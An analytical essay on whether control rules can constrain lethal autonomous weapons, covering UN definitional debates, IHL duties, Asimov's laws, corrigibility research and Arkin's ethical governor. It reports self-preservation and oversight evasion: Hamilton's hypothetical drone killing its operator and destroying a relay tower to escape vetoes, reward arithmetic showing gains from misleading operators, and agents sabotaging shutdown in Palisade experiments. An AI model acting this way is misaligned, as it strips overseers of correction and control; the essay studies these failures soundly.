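# Can machine control rules constrain lethal autonomous weapons?

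## What an autonomous weapon is and where a rule can act on it

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without a human intervening in those steps. United Nations documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapon system" (LAWS), while campaigners against these weapons call them "killer robots". The definition depends on what the weapon does, not on its shape or technology. Some military drones are not autonomous weapons, and some autonomous weapons do not use artificial intelligence, as the news outlet Anews noted in a survey of the debate in late November 2026.

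Someone who activates an autonomous weapon supplies a target profile, the set of sensor characteristics that makes the weapon treat something as a target, such as the emissions of an air defence radar or the outline of a tank. The weapon then searches for anything that matches. Unlike someone who fires a rifle at a particular thing in view, the person who launched the weapon may not know which object it will hit, or when or where.

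Control rules exist because of that ignorance. A control rule is any rule, built into a weapon or into how people use it, that is meant to stop the weapon from attacking what it should not. Proposals range from a line of code to a treaty, and judging one requires knowing which weapons it would cover.

### Drones, missiles and software that fall outside

A remotely piloted drone is an uncrewed aircraft that a person operates from a distance. Software may fly and steady the aircraft, but a person watching the video decides what to strike, so it is not an autonomous weapon.

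A "fire and forget" homing missile is closer to an autonomous weapon because it steers itself after launch, sometimes over a long distance. United States policy still classes it as semi-autonomous, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), because a human identified the target and the automation only guides the missile to it.

Some software recommends targets but does not fire weapons. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives three examples: the Pentagon's Project Maven, which detects and classifies objects in video and satellite imagery; Israel's Habsora, which reportedly cross-references phone, image and location data to suggest targets; and Lattice, a platform from the American company Anduril that combines data from many sensors into one picture. A person must make at least one decision between the software's recommendation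 and an attack, but Sari acknowledges that some of these programs may leave the operator little to do but confirm.

Sari also looks at what "selecting a target" means to an army. Under NATO doctrine, political leaders first decide which kinds of target anyone may consider. Intelligence staff then find candidates, lawyers and planners remove some of them, commanders rank the rest, and a crew finally confirms that the object in front of them is on the list. An autonomous weapon takes over the last part of this process. Using its own sensors and processor, which are far more limited than a headquarters' resources, it matches what it finds against a category that humans wrote earlier. Sari concludes that even a truly autonomous weapon does not select targets entirely by itself, and that a definition should therefore address how the operator and machine divide the work. Control rules can likewise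 bind either the people who write the category or the machine that applies it.

### The definition on the table at the UN

States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. A Group of Governmental Experts has led the discussions since 2017. For years its members could not agree on what counted as an autonomous weapon, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) still found no universally accepted definition.

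The dispute over how to describe an autonomous weapon was largely about verbs. In November 2024 the Group provisionally settled on systems that "identify and/or select" targets and engage them. By September 2025 the draft's wording was only "select and engage", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes the omission of "identify" as one of the most debated matters of that week's session. The word returned in December in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which describes an integrated combination of one or more weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in any of those tasks. A weapon must perform every task joined by "and" to fit the description, so each added verb gives a state another way to argue that its weapon doesn't fit because a human still does that part.

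The December text adds three qualifications. A weapon can fit the description even if a human set the parameters of its targets, and even if a user can employ it without killing anyone, for instance against equipment. The text also allows later changes to the description, including the exclusion of some types of system. A draft of June 2026 slightly reworded the main clause but kept the three verbs.

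The Group finished its work on the night of 4 September 2026, when all 128 parties accepted a set of basic elements, as Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced. Hours earlier, the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read into the record how the Group understood its characterisation. According to an automatic, unofficial United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, and that a system's intended purpose and primary function are irrelevant. The Group had considered and rejected proposals to use those criteria.

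He also explained that the characterisation excludes systems that attack a "specific group of targets", by which he meant only a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If the humans specify a class of targets, such as "tanks", and the machine works out which objects are tanks and which of them to hit, the characterisation still covers the system.

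Several states had raised concerns about this exclusion earlier in the week. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland backed Brazil and Pakistan and called the exclusion a loophole, because the human's assessment of the target becomes more outdated the longer and further a weapon travels. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", which would make clear that a human had picked every member. The chair's reading addresses Bangladesh's concern fairly well but Ireland's less so, because it doesn't limit how old the human's determination can be.

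American policy has the same weakness. Its semi-autonomous category also includes weapons sent against a "specific target group", and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* tests that phrase on a case. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The human chose a formation that no longer exists, and neither the Pentagon's definitions nor the chair's statement settles whether the swarm may now hunt the tanks one by one.

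The characterisation is also not yet binding. Türkiye joined the consensus but recorded its view that the paragraph is merely descriptive and that the text creates no new legal obligations. In November the treaty's parties gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument.

### Weapons already in service

Weapons gained autonomy one function at a time. In American practice, according to the think tank CNAS (2021), computers first helped to acquire and track possible targets, then alerted operators to them, ranked them, timed the shot and guided the munition on its final approach. Today's weapons vary in how many of these functions they automate.

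Some ship and air defence guns have long been able to find and fire at targets on their own. The American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun in service since 1980 and now held by more than twenty other states, searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at targets, then checks whether it destroyed them, with no operator input during the engagement. The Dutch Goalkeeper does similar work, and the German MANTIS is built to stop rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Sari points out that these systems have troubled few people because they shoot mainly at missiles and aircraft, which are military by nature, in places where civilians are mostly absent.

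Anti-radar loitering munitions travel further from their owners. A loitering munition flies over an area, waits for a target and destroys itself when it strikes. Israel's Harpy has attacked radar emitters this way since the early 1990s. Its maker describes it as fully autonomous, according to Eurasia Review's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which lists exports to Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey.

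Many newer drones automate only the last part of the flight. With earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, a human chose the target and flew the weapon until the final dive, but the weapon could keep pursuing the target if it lost the data link. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on airfields deep inside Russia, operators picked the final targets on their screens, and onboard software could keep a drone on course if the radio signal failed.

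Whether Anduril's Altius drones count as autonomous weapons depends on the definition. Just Security reports that they can recognise and track targets and run a whole mission unaided, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on each attack. Just Security reads the American definition as covering weapons that are both able and authorised to attack alone, which would exclude the Altius. The Geneva chair's test is based on capability, so it would probably include the Altius. Unless a rule on "autonomous weapons" also defines them by capability, a government could accept it and exempt a large part of its arsenal by keeping a human approval step in the manual.

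Claims about machines that find and attack vehicles or people on their own rest on weaker evidence. Ukrainian intelligence says that the V2U, a Russian loitering munition deployed in February 2025, can find, select and attack targets without an operator. Ukraine is a party to the war, though the claim may well be true. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to any operator. Some analysts took this to mean that the drones were fully autonomous, which STM, the manufacturer, disputes. Just Security found no report that the United States fields offensive weapons of this kind, and no official denial. American policy does not forbid them.

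Claims about how widespread autonomous weapons are depend on which systems are counted. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that these systems were not yet in widespread development. An AFP dispatch in The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), reported in September that countries were already developing and using weapons that select targets and apply force by themselves. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) cited growing reports of battlefield use. AFP's statement would be true even if Phalanx and Harpy were the only such weapons. As of late 2026, it is unclear how often, if ever, a machine has selected and attacked a vehicle or a person near civilians without a human choosing that target, and wreckage seldom shows whether a human or a machine made the choice.

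### What the law asks, and of whom

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict and applies to these weapons as to any other. Three of its duties apply to every attack. Distinction requires the attacker to direct attacks only at military targets, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precaution requires the attacker to take feasible care to spare civilians, including doing everything feasible to verify that the target is military.

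An attacker must verify what a target is before judging proportionality, because they cannot weigh civilian harm against the value of a target they have not identified. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of IHL, suggests that the operator of an autonomous weapon must complete this verification before launch. Sari argues that this is impossible, because the duty applies to the actual object under attack and nobody knows at launch which object that will be. If he is right, part of a legal duty remains unfulfilled while the weapon is in the air, and either a human has to return to the decision or the machine has to do work on which a human's compliance depends.

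The Group's December 2025 text places legal obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". Saying that a weapon "complies with the law" therefore means that people can use it without breaking the law.

A weapon is usually said to have a human "in the loop" if a human must approve each attack, and "on the loop" if it attacks unless a human stops it. If the human does nothing, whether from distraction, overload or a jammed radio, the strike goes ahead only in the second case. The Congressional Research Service matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to its human-supervised one. The match is loose, since a semi-autonomous missile may need only one human choice, made well before impact. Many states and campaigners demand more than a human in the loop. They want "meaningful human control", which requires humans to keep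 enough knowledge, time and power over an attack for the decision to be really theirs.

### Five places to put a rule

A rule can act on the machine's goals, meaning the outcomes its software selects actions to achieve. Examples are "obey your commander" and "do not harm civilians."

A rule can filter a weapon's decisions. The weapon's targeting software proposes an attack, and a separate component checks the proposal against coded criteria and blocks the attack if it doesn't meet them. The best-known design is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor".

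Mission limits, by contrast, need no judgment about a particular target. Before launch, people set the area, duration, type of target and number of attacks, and provide for recall or self-deactivation. The December 2025 text lists all of these and adds that the system must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a human.

A rule can also act on the human operator, for example by requiring them to approve each strike or to watch the weapon and abort if needed. Law imposed from outside can also ban building a weapon, buying it or using it in certain ways. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) proposed two rules of this kind. One would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and the other would restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A house would not qualify, even if it contained a command post.

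The five places where a rule can act differ in timing. Outside law can take effect years before a battle, and mission limits can take effect at launch. A goal or a filter has to work in flight, using whatever data the sensors provide, perhaps with no one watching.

### Five tests for any rule

The rule has to be stated exactly enough that two people, or a person and a program, would apply it the same way. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the US government has explained that "appropriate" is flexible and has no fixed level. A programmer cannot implement that requirement, though it may be sensible guidance for commanders.

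Applying a rule depends on whether the weapon, or the person supervising it, can sense what the rule refers to. For example, the rule "Do not attack civilians" refers to a legal status, which no camera registers directly.

To enforce the rule, some part of the weapon or the chain of command must be able to stop a forbidden attack in time.

The maker of an autonomous weapon may be able to verify that the rule is in place and works, but an enemy, an ally or a court cannot. States made verification harder in September. Human Rights Watch reports that references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were cut from the final text, and it blames Russia and the United States, among others, for the cuts.

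A rule may fail when an enemy or the weapon's owner gains by breaking it. An enemy can jam a radio link or disguise a truck. Just Security reports that some weapons can already attack alone and that only a standing order keeps a human in the decision. The owner of such a weapon can drop the rule within hours, and has most reason to do so when radio links are failing and the battle is going badly.

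### An invented example

In an invented example with invented numbers, a commander launches a loitering munition to search 100 square kilometres for 30 minutes. Of the 200 vehicles in the area, four are tanks and the rest are cars, lorries and farm machinery. The munition's target profile is "tank", and nobody has given it the tanks' locations or specified which one to hit.

Its recognition software flags 95% of the tanks it examines as tanks, but it also wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles. When the software flags a vehicle, the weapon can attack at once without human approval, unless a control rule prevents it.

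Under the chair's understanding, this munition is an autonomous weapon because the commander chose a class of target and left the machine to find its members. If scouts had seen the four tanks in a column and the commander had sent the munition against that column, the exclusion for a specific group of targets might have applied, even though the airframe, the software and the 196 other vehicles in the area would have been the same.

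## Rules of obedience, self-preservation and avoiding harm

The best-known control rules come from Isaac Asimov's (1942) science fiction story *Runaround*, in which the manufacturer builds three laws into every robot. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the First or Second.

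Asimov's three laws all act on a machine's goals. Each has a counterpart in the debate over autonomous weapons, though few people would propose his exact wording for a missile. The counterparts are that a weapon should spare people who are not targets, that it should obey its commander, and that it should, or should not, defend itself.

### How two rules cancelled out

In the story, two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool 17 miles away. They need it to repair the equipment that keeps them alive. Five hours later Speedy has not returned, and when they plot its position they find that it has circled the pool four times in two hours.

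The laws in Speedy's brain work as opposing pressures of different strengths. An engineer gave the order casually, so the Second Law pulls weakly. The manufacturer had strengthened the Third Law in this model because the robot was as expensive as a battleship. Carbon monoxide seeps from the ground near the pool and corrodes iron, so the danger grows as Speedy approaches. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the order pulls with a strength of 5 and the danger pushes back with a strength of 100 divided by the distance in metres. At 100 metres the push is only 1 and Speedy advances, but at 20 metres the push equals the pull. Speedy circles at that distance and neither fetches the selenium nor comes home.

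A strict ranking would have prevented this. If any order, however casual, outranked any danger to the robot, Speedy would have walked into the gas. The engineers' written rules were ranked, but the robot weighed them against each other, and the manufacturer had changed one of the weights. A weapon's buyer could face the same problem. The contract may put obedience first while the software adds up scores, and a programmer who wants to protect an expensive aircraft can give self-preservation enough weight to override an order. Someone would have to inspect the weights, or test the weapon with both urgent and casual orders, to discover this, because the written rule would not reveal it.

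The engineers first try to drive Speedy away by releasing more carbon monoxide, but Speedy settles into a new balance and drifts back as the gas disperses. One of them, Powell, then walks into the lethal sunlight, and Speedy rescues him because the First Law overrides the other two. Just before the rescue, an older robot also comes to save Powell and ignores his order to stop. It is following the laws correctly, since preventing harm outranks obedience. A weapon with the same duty would ignore a stop order whenever its software predicted that stopping would let someone be hurt.

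### What happens without the First Law

The First Law forbids most weapons. Singer (2009), in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, points out that harming people is the whole purpose of putting a missile on a drone. The loitering munition in the invented example breaks the First Law when it hits a crewed tank. A Phalanx gun that shoots down an incoming missile does not break it, because the gun destroys an object and protects the sailors. The law's inaction clause would even require the gun to fire. The same gun would break the law if it fired at a crewed aircraft.

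The First Law also gives contradictory instructions in battle. In Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines* (2017), the philosopher Tom Sorell considers a drone that kills attackers to save its controller's fellow citizens. The drone prevents harm, as the law requires, but does so by causing harm, which the law forbids.

A military version would therefore need different words. The National Interest's *The Third Offset Must Update Asimov's Laws of Robotics* predicts that armed forces will replace "human" with "friend", so that a robot may not injure a friend or let one come to harm. The machine would apply this rule through a more complex form of "identification friend or foe", the methods forces use to recognise their own side. But the rule would not cover enemy civilians or wounded or surrendering enemy soldiers, although the law of war protects all of them. Singer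 recalls an Asimov story in which robots recognise only one group of people as human and carry out genocide without breaking any of their laws. The "friend" version would deliberately build a similar gap into a weapon.

The clause about inaction causes trouble whether the army keeps it or drops it. If the army keeps it, the rule becomes a duty to attack anything that threatens a friend. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) retells a story in which designers drop it, so robots may not injure people but may let them come to harm. Such a robot could release a heavy weight above someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then not catch it. Similarly, a munition might dive at a tank when nobody else is near, and a bus might then pull up alongside. If the rule covers only the decision to dive, nothing requires the munition to turn away.

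An army could instead forbid the machine to injure anyone except a lawful target. That rule would be far better, but it depends on the whole law of war, which someone would have to translate into software. If the army deletes the First Law without replacing it, it also removes the only exception to the Second Law, and obedience becomes the highest rule.

### Whose orders, and which orders

Asimov's Second Law covers orders from any human being. As Clarke notes, it gives no special status to a robot's owner, so anyone else can override the owner's instructions. An attacker could disable a robotic security guard by telling it to wait. Singer asks whether he would want Osama bin Laden to be able to command his robot.

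An army would limit obedience to its own commanders and check their identity with a password or cryptographic key. The weapon would then obey whoever held the key, including an enemy who stole it. Unlike most captured soldiers, the weapon would also fight for an enemy who captured it and changed its list of commanders.

Even a genuine order needs interpretation. Clarke describes a robot that is told to pull a bar "firmly" and bends it, because it is much stronger than the person who gave the order. He also describes a murder in which someone tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve it. Neither robot knowingly harms anyone. Military targeting divides work similarly. One program may suggest a type of target, another may plan the route, and a munition may find and hit the object. A rule against harm in only one of these systems can fail to prevent harm that they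 cause together.

The harder case is a legitimate commander who gives an unlawful order. If the commander in the invented example changed the target profile from "tank" to "any vehicle" and sent the munition to a road full of refugees, a perfectly obedient munition would attack them.

A soldier who received that order could not simply blame the commander. Under Article 33 of the *Rome Statute*, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a superior's order excuses a person only if they were legally obliged to obey it, they did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful, so the excuse can apply only to other crimes, such as some war crimes.

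Article 33 removes an excuse but does not itself tell soldiers to disobey. ICRC teaching material says that soldiers must refuse an order they believe to be unlawful, because they owe more loyalty to their state and its laws than to a commander. It acknowledges that this is much harder to do than to say. Courts have given little guidance on where the limit lies. The Lieber Institute's *Al Hassan Symposium* describes Article 33 as a contested compromise, and criticizes as a poor start the three pages given to this defence in the first International Criminal Court judgment to consider it.

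Replacing soldiers with obedient weapons removes people who might refuse an order. The commander remains responsible for the order but no longer needs anyone else to carry it out. The amount of protection lost depends on how often soldiers refuse, and the ICRC's admission suggests that nobody should assume they usually would.

A designer could let the weapon refuse as well, for instance by adding Arkin's ethical governor, but then the software has to recognise an unlawful order. A more modest option is to let the weapon reject an order to attack but never an order to stop. An enemy could then disarm it with a forged stop order, like the attacker who tells Clarke's security guard to wait. The army would lose an attack, whereas obeying a forged order to fire could kill civilians.

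### A weapon that does not need to survive

In a 2017 chapter for the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), Ronald Arkin reverses Asimov's Third Law, under which a robot must protect itself. He argues that an armed robot needs little or no drive to preserve itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure about a target. A soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at an approaching car because waiting could be fatal. A robot can wait, because if the car does contain a bomb, the military loses a machine rather than a soldier. Arkin adds that robots lack the fear and anger that can distort a soldier's judgment.

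Arkin's argument shows that a robot can wait for better evidence before firing, but its owner still decides how much evidence it needs. The munition in the invented example has 30 minutes to find a tank. If it cannot land and be used again, every doubtful vehicle it leaves alone increases the chance of wasting it, and a commander who is short of munitions may set it to attack on weaker evidence. Holding fire can also endanger other people, such as nearby troops whom the doubtful vehicle may be about to shoot. At the time, Arkin described the field as being in the early stages of basic research and thought battlefield use was probably a decade or two away.

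There are also good reasons to let a weapon protect itself. An uncrewed aircraft or ship can be very expensive, and an enemy who captures one can study its software. Remote control is often too slow to save the machine. The robotics researchers Robin Murphy and David Woods wrote that a robot that must wait for its operator to react is like an astronaut who needs mission control's permission to duck. Singer counters that armies use robots precisely because they can risk losing them on missions, and that a survival instinct would defeat this purpose.

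The dispute is easier to resolve if the rule treats evasion and shooting separately. A drone that turns away from a missile or climbs out of range endangers few people. If it may also shoot back, its software has to identify an attacker in seconds, often from poor data. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after mistaking it for an attacking fighter. Arkin uses the case to show how people under stress fit new information to what they already believe, and he thinks designers can build robots without this weakness. But the crew were acting in self-defence, and a machine ordered to protect itself would have just as little time to decide.

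A rule could therefore let an uncrewed weapon evade attack but forbid it to use force only to save itself. Guns that protect a crewed ship would need separate treatment because they defend the people on board. States have begun to argue about self-protection too, and Türkiye has recorded a reservation on it at the UN talks.

### The drone that turned on its operator

Almost any goal can give a machine a reason to resist being switched off, even without a survival instinct, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story about this at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. In the story, a simulated drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator could forbid individual strikes. The drone killed the operator because the vetoes kept it from earning points.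 When its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's messages.

Newspapers around the world reported this as a real simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken, that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run such a test. He still considered the outcome plausible. The story is therefore not evidence of how real drones behave, but its reasoning is sound, as simple arithmetic shows.

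Suppose each destroyed site is worth 10 points and nothing else counts. The drone finds ten sites, and the operator vetoes three strikes. If the drone obeys, it scores 70. If it blocks the vetoes and treats silence as permission, it scores 100, so the operator's control lowers its score by 30 points. A penalty of 1,000 points for killing the operator would outweigh the gain from doing so, but the drone could still gain 30 points by destroying the tower, switching off its own receiver or striking before a message can arrive. The programmer would have to anticipate and penalise every such method.

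The story depends on the drone being allowed to strike when its operator doesn't respond. If it needs a "yes" before every strike, it can't earn points after cutting the link. This is a strong argument for keeping a human in the loop rather than on the loop. But the drone would still gain from anything that produced more approvals, including giving the operator a misleading picture of the target.

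The effect of rewarding obedience depends on the size of the reward. Suppose a strike earns the drone 10 points. If accepting a veto earns 8, the drone still loses 2 points with each veto, so it has an incentive to avoid them. If accepting a veto earns 12, the drone gains by proposing terrible targets that the operator is sure to reject. Only a reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives.

### Two attempts to make a machine accept a stop order

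Nate Soares and colleagues studied this balance in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call a machine corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down. One approach that they examined, utility indifference, generalises the 10-point reward. The machine has a normal goal, with a value U_N, and a shutdown goal, with a value U_S. If nobody presses the stop button, it receives U_N. If somebody does, it receives U_S plus a compensation θ:

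θ = (expected U_N if nobody presses the button) − (expected U_S if somebody does)

Adding θ makes the two outcomes equally valuable in the machine's own estimate, so the machine gains nothing by preventing someone from pressing the button or by provoking them to press it. Once someone has pressed the button, the machine can no longer change θ, so it does best by pursuing the shutdown goal.

This works only if the machine really maximises the combined value and the designers have defined shutdown correctly. Even then, an indifferent machine has no reason to keep the button working. It would not restore a jammed radio link if doing so used a little fuel that it needed for its mission. It also has no reason to make other machines obey the button, which would be a serious weakness in a drone that directed a swarm. In the simplest version, the machine can even gain by arranging for people to press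 the button only when the mission would have gone badly. Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they had examined met all their requirements.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models a machine that is designed to follow a human's preferences but is uncertain what they are. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. The human's decision gives the machine information about those preferences. If the human always chooses correctly, proposing the action is never worse than the other two options, because the human allows good actions and stops bad ones.

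The same arithmetic applies if a munition is unsure what a vehicle is and its operator can tell. Suppose that destroying a tank is worth 10 and destroying any other vehicle is worth −30. A perfect operator approves every attack on a tank and no others. A fallible operator approves 90% of attacks on tanks and 20% of attacks on other vehicles. The expected values are:

| Chance that the vehicle is a tank | Attack at once | Switch off | Ask a perfect operator | Ask a fallible operator |
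|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | −10 | 0 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 0 | 9.9 | 8.85 |

A munition that is 50% sure does best by asking its operator, even a fallible one. At 99%, it still does best by asking a perfect operator, but does better by bypassing a fallible one. So the machine has a reason to defer only while it is uncertain enough relative to how often the operator makes mistakes. Its level of uncertainty also has to be justified, because a munition that is wrongly 99% sure has the same reason to bypass its operator as one that is rightly sure. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) showed that programming errors in the machine's model of human values can also remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

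The table also assumes that waiting is free. In battle, the tank may drive away while the operator thinks.

The munition also has no reason to ask a commander who does not care about civilians. For that commander, destroying a vehicle other than a tank is worth 0 instead of −30. At a 50% chance of a tank, attacking at once and asking first are then both worth 5, and asking would save nobody. Both papers are about making a machine accept human control, so even complete success would not solve the problem of unlawful orders.

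### Which weapons have goals like these

Public descriptions suggest that Phalanx and Harpy attack whatever matches their target profile. Unlike Hamilton's drone, they do not compare long-term plans or predict what an operator will do, so they cannot work out that cutting a radio link would help them. Getting such a weapon to follow a stop order is an engineering problem. The order works if the signal arrives in time and the weapon can abort, and designers need a separate provision for a failed radio link.

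In weapons that recognise targets with machine learning, a program adjusts the recognition software during training to improve a score based on its errors. In use, the software often only labels images and does not plan how to improve that score. It may label a lorry as a tank, but it would not try to get rid of the person who could correct it.

Software that learns to choose actions for a reward is closer to Hamilton's story. In 2023 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested such software by having it fly a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board, in mock dogfights against an ordinary crewed F-16. There is no good public evidence that any army has fielded a weapon that plans how to evade its operator's control. AI agents based on language models usually stop when told to, but in experiments that Palisade Research published in 2025, some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their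 tasks.

Anyone judging a new weapon should therefore find out whether its software chooses between plans by predicting how each will score, and whether those predictions include what the operator might do. Elaborate rules about obedience are unnecessary if the software does neither, but if it does both, the weapon needs more than a line in the manual about following orders.

### Putting the duties on people

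Murphy and Woods rewrote Asimov's laws in 2009. Their first law bars people from deploying a robot unless the whole system of humans and machines meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires a robot to respond to people according to their roles. The third gives the robot enough independence to protect itself, provided that it can hand over control smoothly.

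In Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009), Woods justified changing Asimov's laws by complaining that our culture's view of robots had always been "anti-people, pro-robot". He and Murphy objected that Asimov made the robot responsible for safety, even though the law treats a robot as a product. After an accident, investigators look for the people who built the robot, instructed it or failed to stop it.

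The rewritten laws deal with several of the problems above. A robot that responds according to roles can ignore a hacker, or ask a superior to confirm an order when someone exceeds their authority. The deployment rule would make the army responsible for judging whether the hypothetical munition's 2% error rate is acceptable when there are 196 vehicles that are not tanks. An officer who ignores that rule, unlike a munition, can lose their job or go to prison.

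The phrase "highest legal and professional standards" does not specify an acceptable error rate, and an army that judges its own weapons can apply the phrase leniently. *Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016) criticizes the new laws for assuming, like Asimov's, that a robot can make moral decisions, when those decisions depend on humans and machines working together. This criticism fits the second law better than the first, which sets a rule for people.

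Singer also wants to shift attention to people. He asks what code of ethics a young roboticist could consult, who decides what engineers build, and who may use the result. He gives three reasons for rejecting Asimov's laws: they are a fictional plot device, nobody knows how to program them, and military customers want robots that do almost the opposite. He supports the second reason by quoting Rodney Brooks of iRobot, a company that made military robots as well as vacuum cleaners. Brooks said that he could not build the laws into his machines.

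Clarke concluded that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots. To write down everything Asimov's stories took for granted, he needed several more laws, including one that forbids a robot to act unless the laws govern its actions and another that forbids it to help build robots without them. Each addition created new terms to define and new conflicts to settle. He also thought designers could not effectively test whether complex military systems comply with their rules, because enemies actively interfere with the systems.

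This conclusion is too strong for Clarke's evidence. Asimov wrote the stories to make the laws fail in interesting ways, and Clarke quotes him as saying that the laws' ambiguity provided the conflicts he needed for new plots. The stories can show how rules might fail, but not how often they would, or that narrower rules must fail too. A narrower rule such as "Never fire outside this area" avoids most of the difficulties Clarke finds in "injure", "human" and "harm".

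Asimov's laws also have some merits that their critics tend to overlook. They specify which rule takes priority when two conflict, which many real policies do not. They also limit which orders a machine must obey. Brooks's objection has weakened a little. Arkin's UNODA chapter describes work in Bristol by Vanderelst and Winfield, who added a separate layer of software to a robot's ordinary controller. This layer predicts and evaluates the result of a proposed action, and can suggest a better action. They tested a version of Asimov's laws this way on two small humanoid robots. The laboratory test was very far from battlefield conditions, but it shows that programmers can implement ranked rules if they can define harm and the machine can predict it.

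## Writing the law of war into software

A rule that limits a weapon to lawful targets requires the law of war to be written in a form a computer can apply. From 2006, the US Army Research Office funded a three-year attempt to do this at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The project's final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), described the goal as an artificial "conscience" that would restrain a robot according to the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a military's own orders about when its forces may fire.

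The main result was the ethical governor, named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that controls the robot and the hardware that releases the weapon, and can cancel a proposed attack. It does not search for targets and has no sensors of its own.

### How the governor decides

The governor works from a list of constraints, which are either prohibitions (situations in which the robot must not fire) or obligations (situations in which it must). Each constraint has a plain-language explanation for the operator, a logical formula for the computer, and a switch that turns it on or off for a particular mission.

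Prohibitions drawn from the law of war are stored in long-term memory and carry over from mission to mission. Nobody can change them without two-key permission. The rules of engagement for a single mission are stored in short-term memory. They contain obligations, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged", and extra prohibitions, such as a ban on firing outside a marked zone.

One part of the governor turns data from the sensors, the mission plan and outside intelligence into the factual statements that the formulas require, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". The recognition software also assigns each target a degree of certainty, and people set the minimum level before the mission. The governor produces a new set of statements each time the control software proposes an attack.

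Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, give the order in which the governor then tests the proposal. The attack goes ahead only if all of these conditions hold:

1. A commander has authorised lethal force and someone has accepted responsibility, the target has military value, and the recognition software is certain enough of what it is.
2. Every active prohibition is false.
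3. At least one active obligation is true.
4. Some way of attacking keeps the expected collateral damage, meaning incidental harm to civilians and their property, within the limit for that target.

If T stands for the first condition, C for the last, and P and O for the individual prohibitions and obligations, then:

fire = T and not (P₁ or P₂ or …) and (O₁ or O₂ or …) and C

A single true prohibition is enough to stop an attack, however many obligations favour it.

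The third condition makes the governor stricter than the law, which allows a soldier to attack a lawful target but seldom requires it. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, justify this on grounds of responsibility, because the operator must read and accept each obligation before launch, which leaves a record of who told the robot to fire at what. But this safeguard depends on how well people write the obligations. If a commander adds "engage all vehicles", only a prohibition on attacking civilians still protects civilian cars and lorries, and it works only if the software can identify them as civilian.

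### Choosing a weapon and a release point

If a proposed attack meets the first three conditions, the governor searches for a way to carry it out. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and checks every position from which the robot could release it successfully. It rejects any position where doing so would violate a prohibition, for example because the blast would reach a hospital. For each remaining position it estimates the casualties and the damage to buildings, and it keeps the position with the lowest total.

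A table sets the limit on that total according to the target's military necessity, rated from 1 to 5. It permits no collateral damage at 1, a low level at 2, a medium level at 3 and 4, and a high level at 5. If the first weapon would exceed the limit even from its best position, the governor tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, it cancels the attack. The designers made up the limits for the demonstration.

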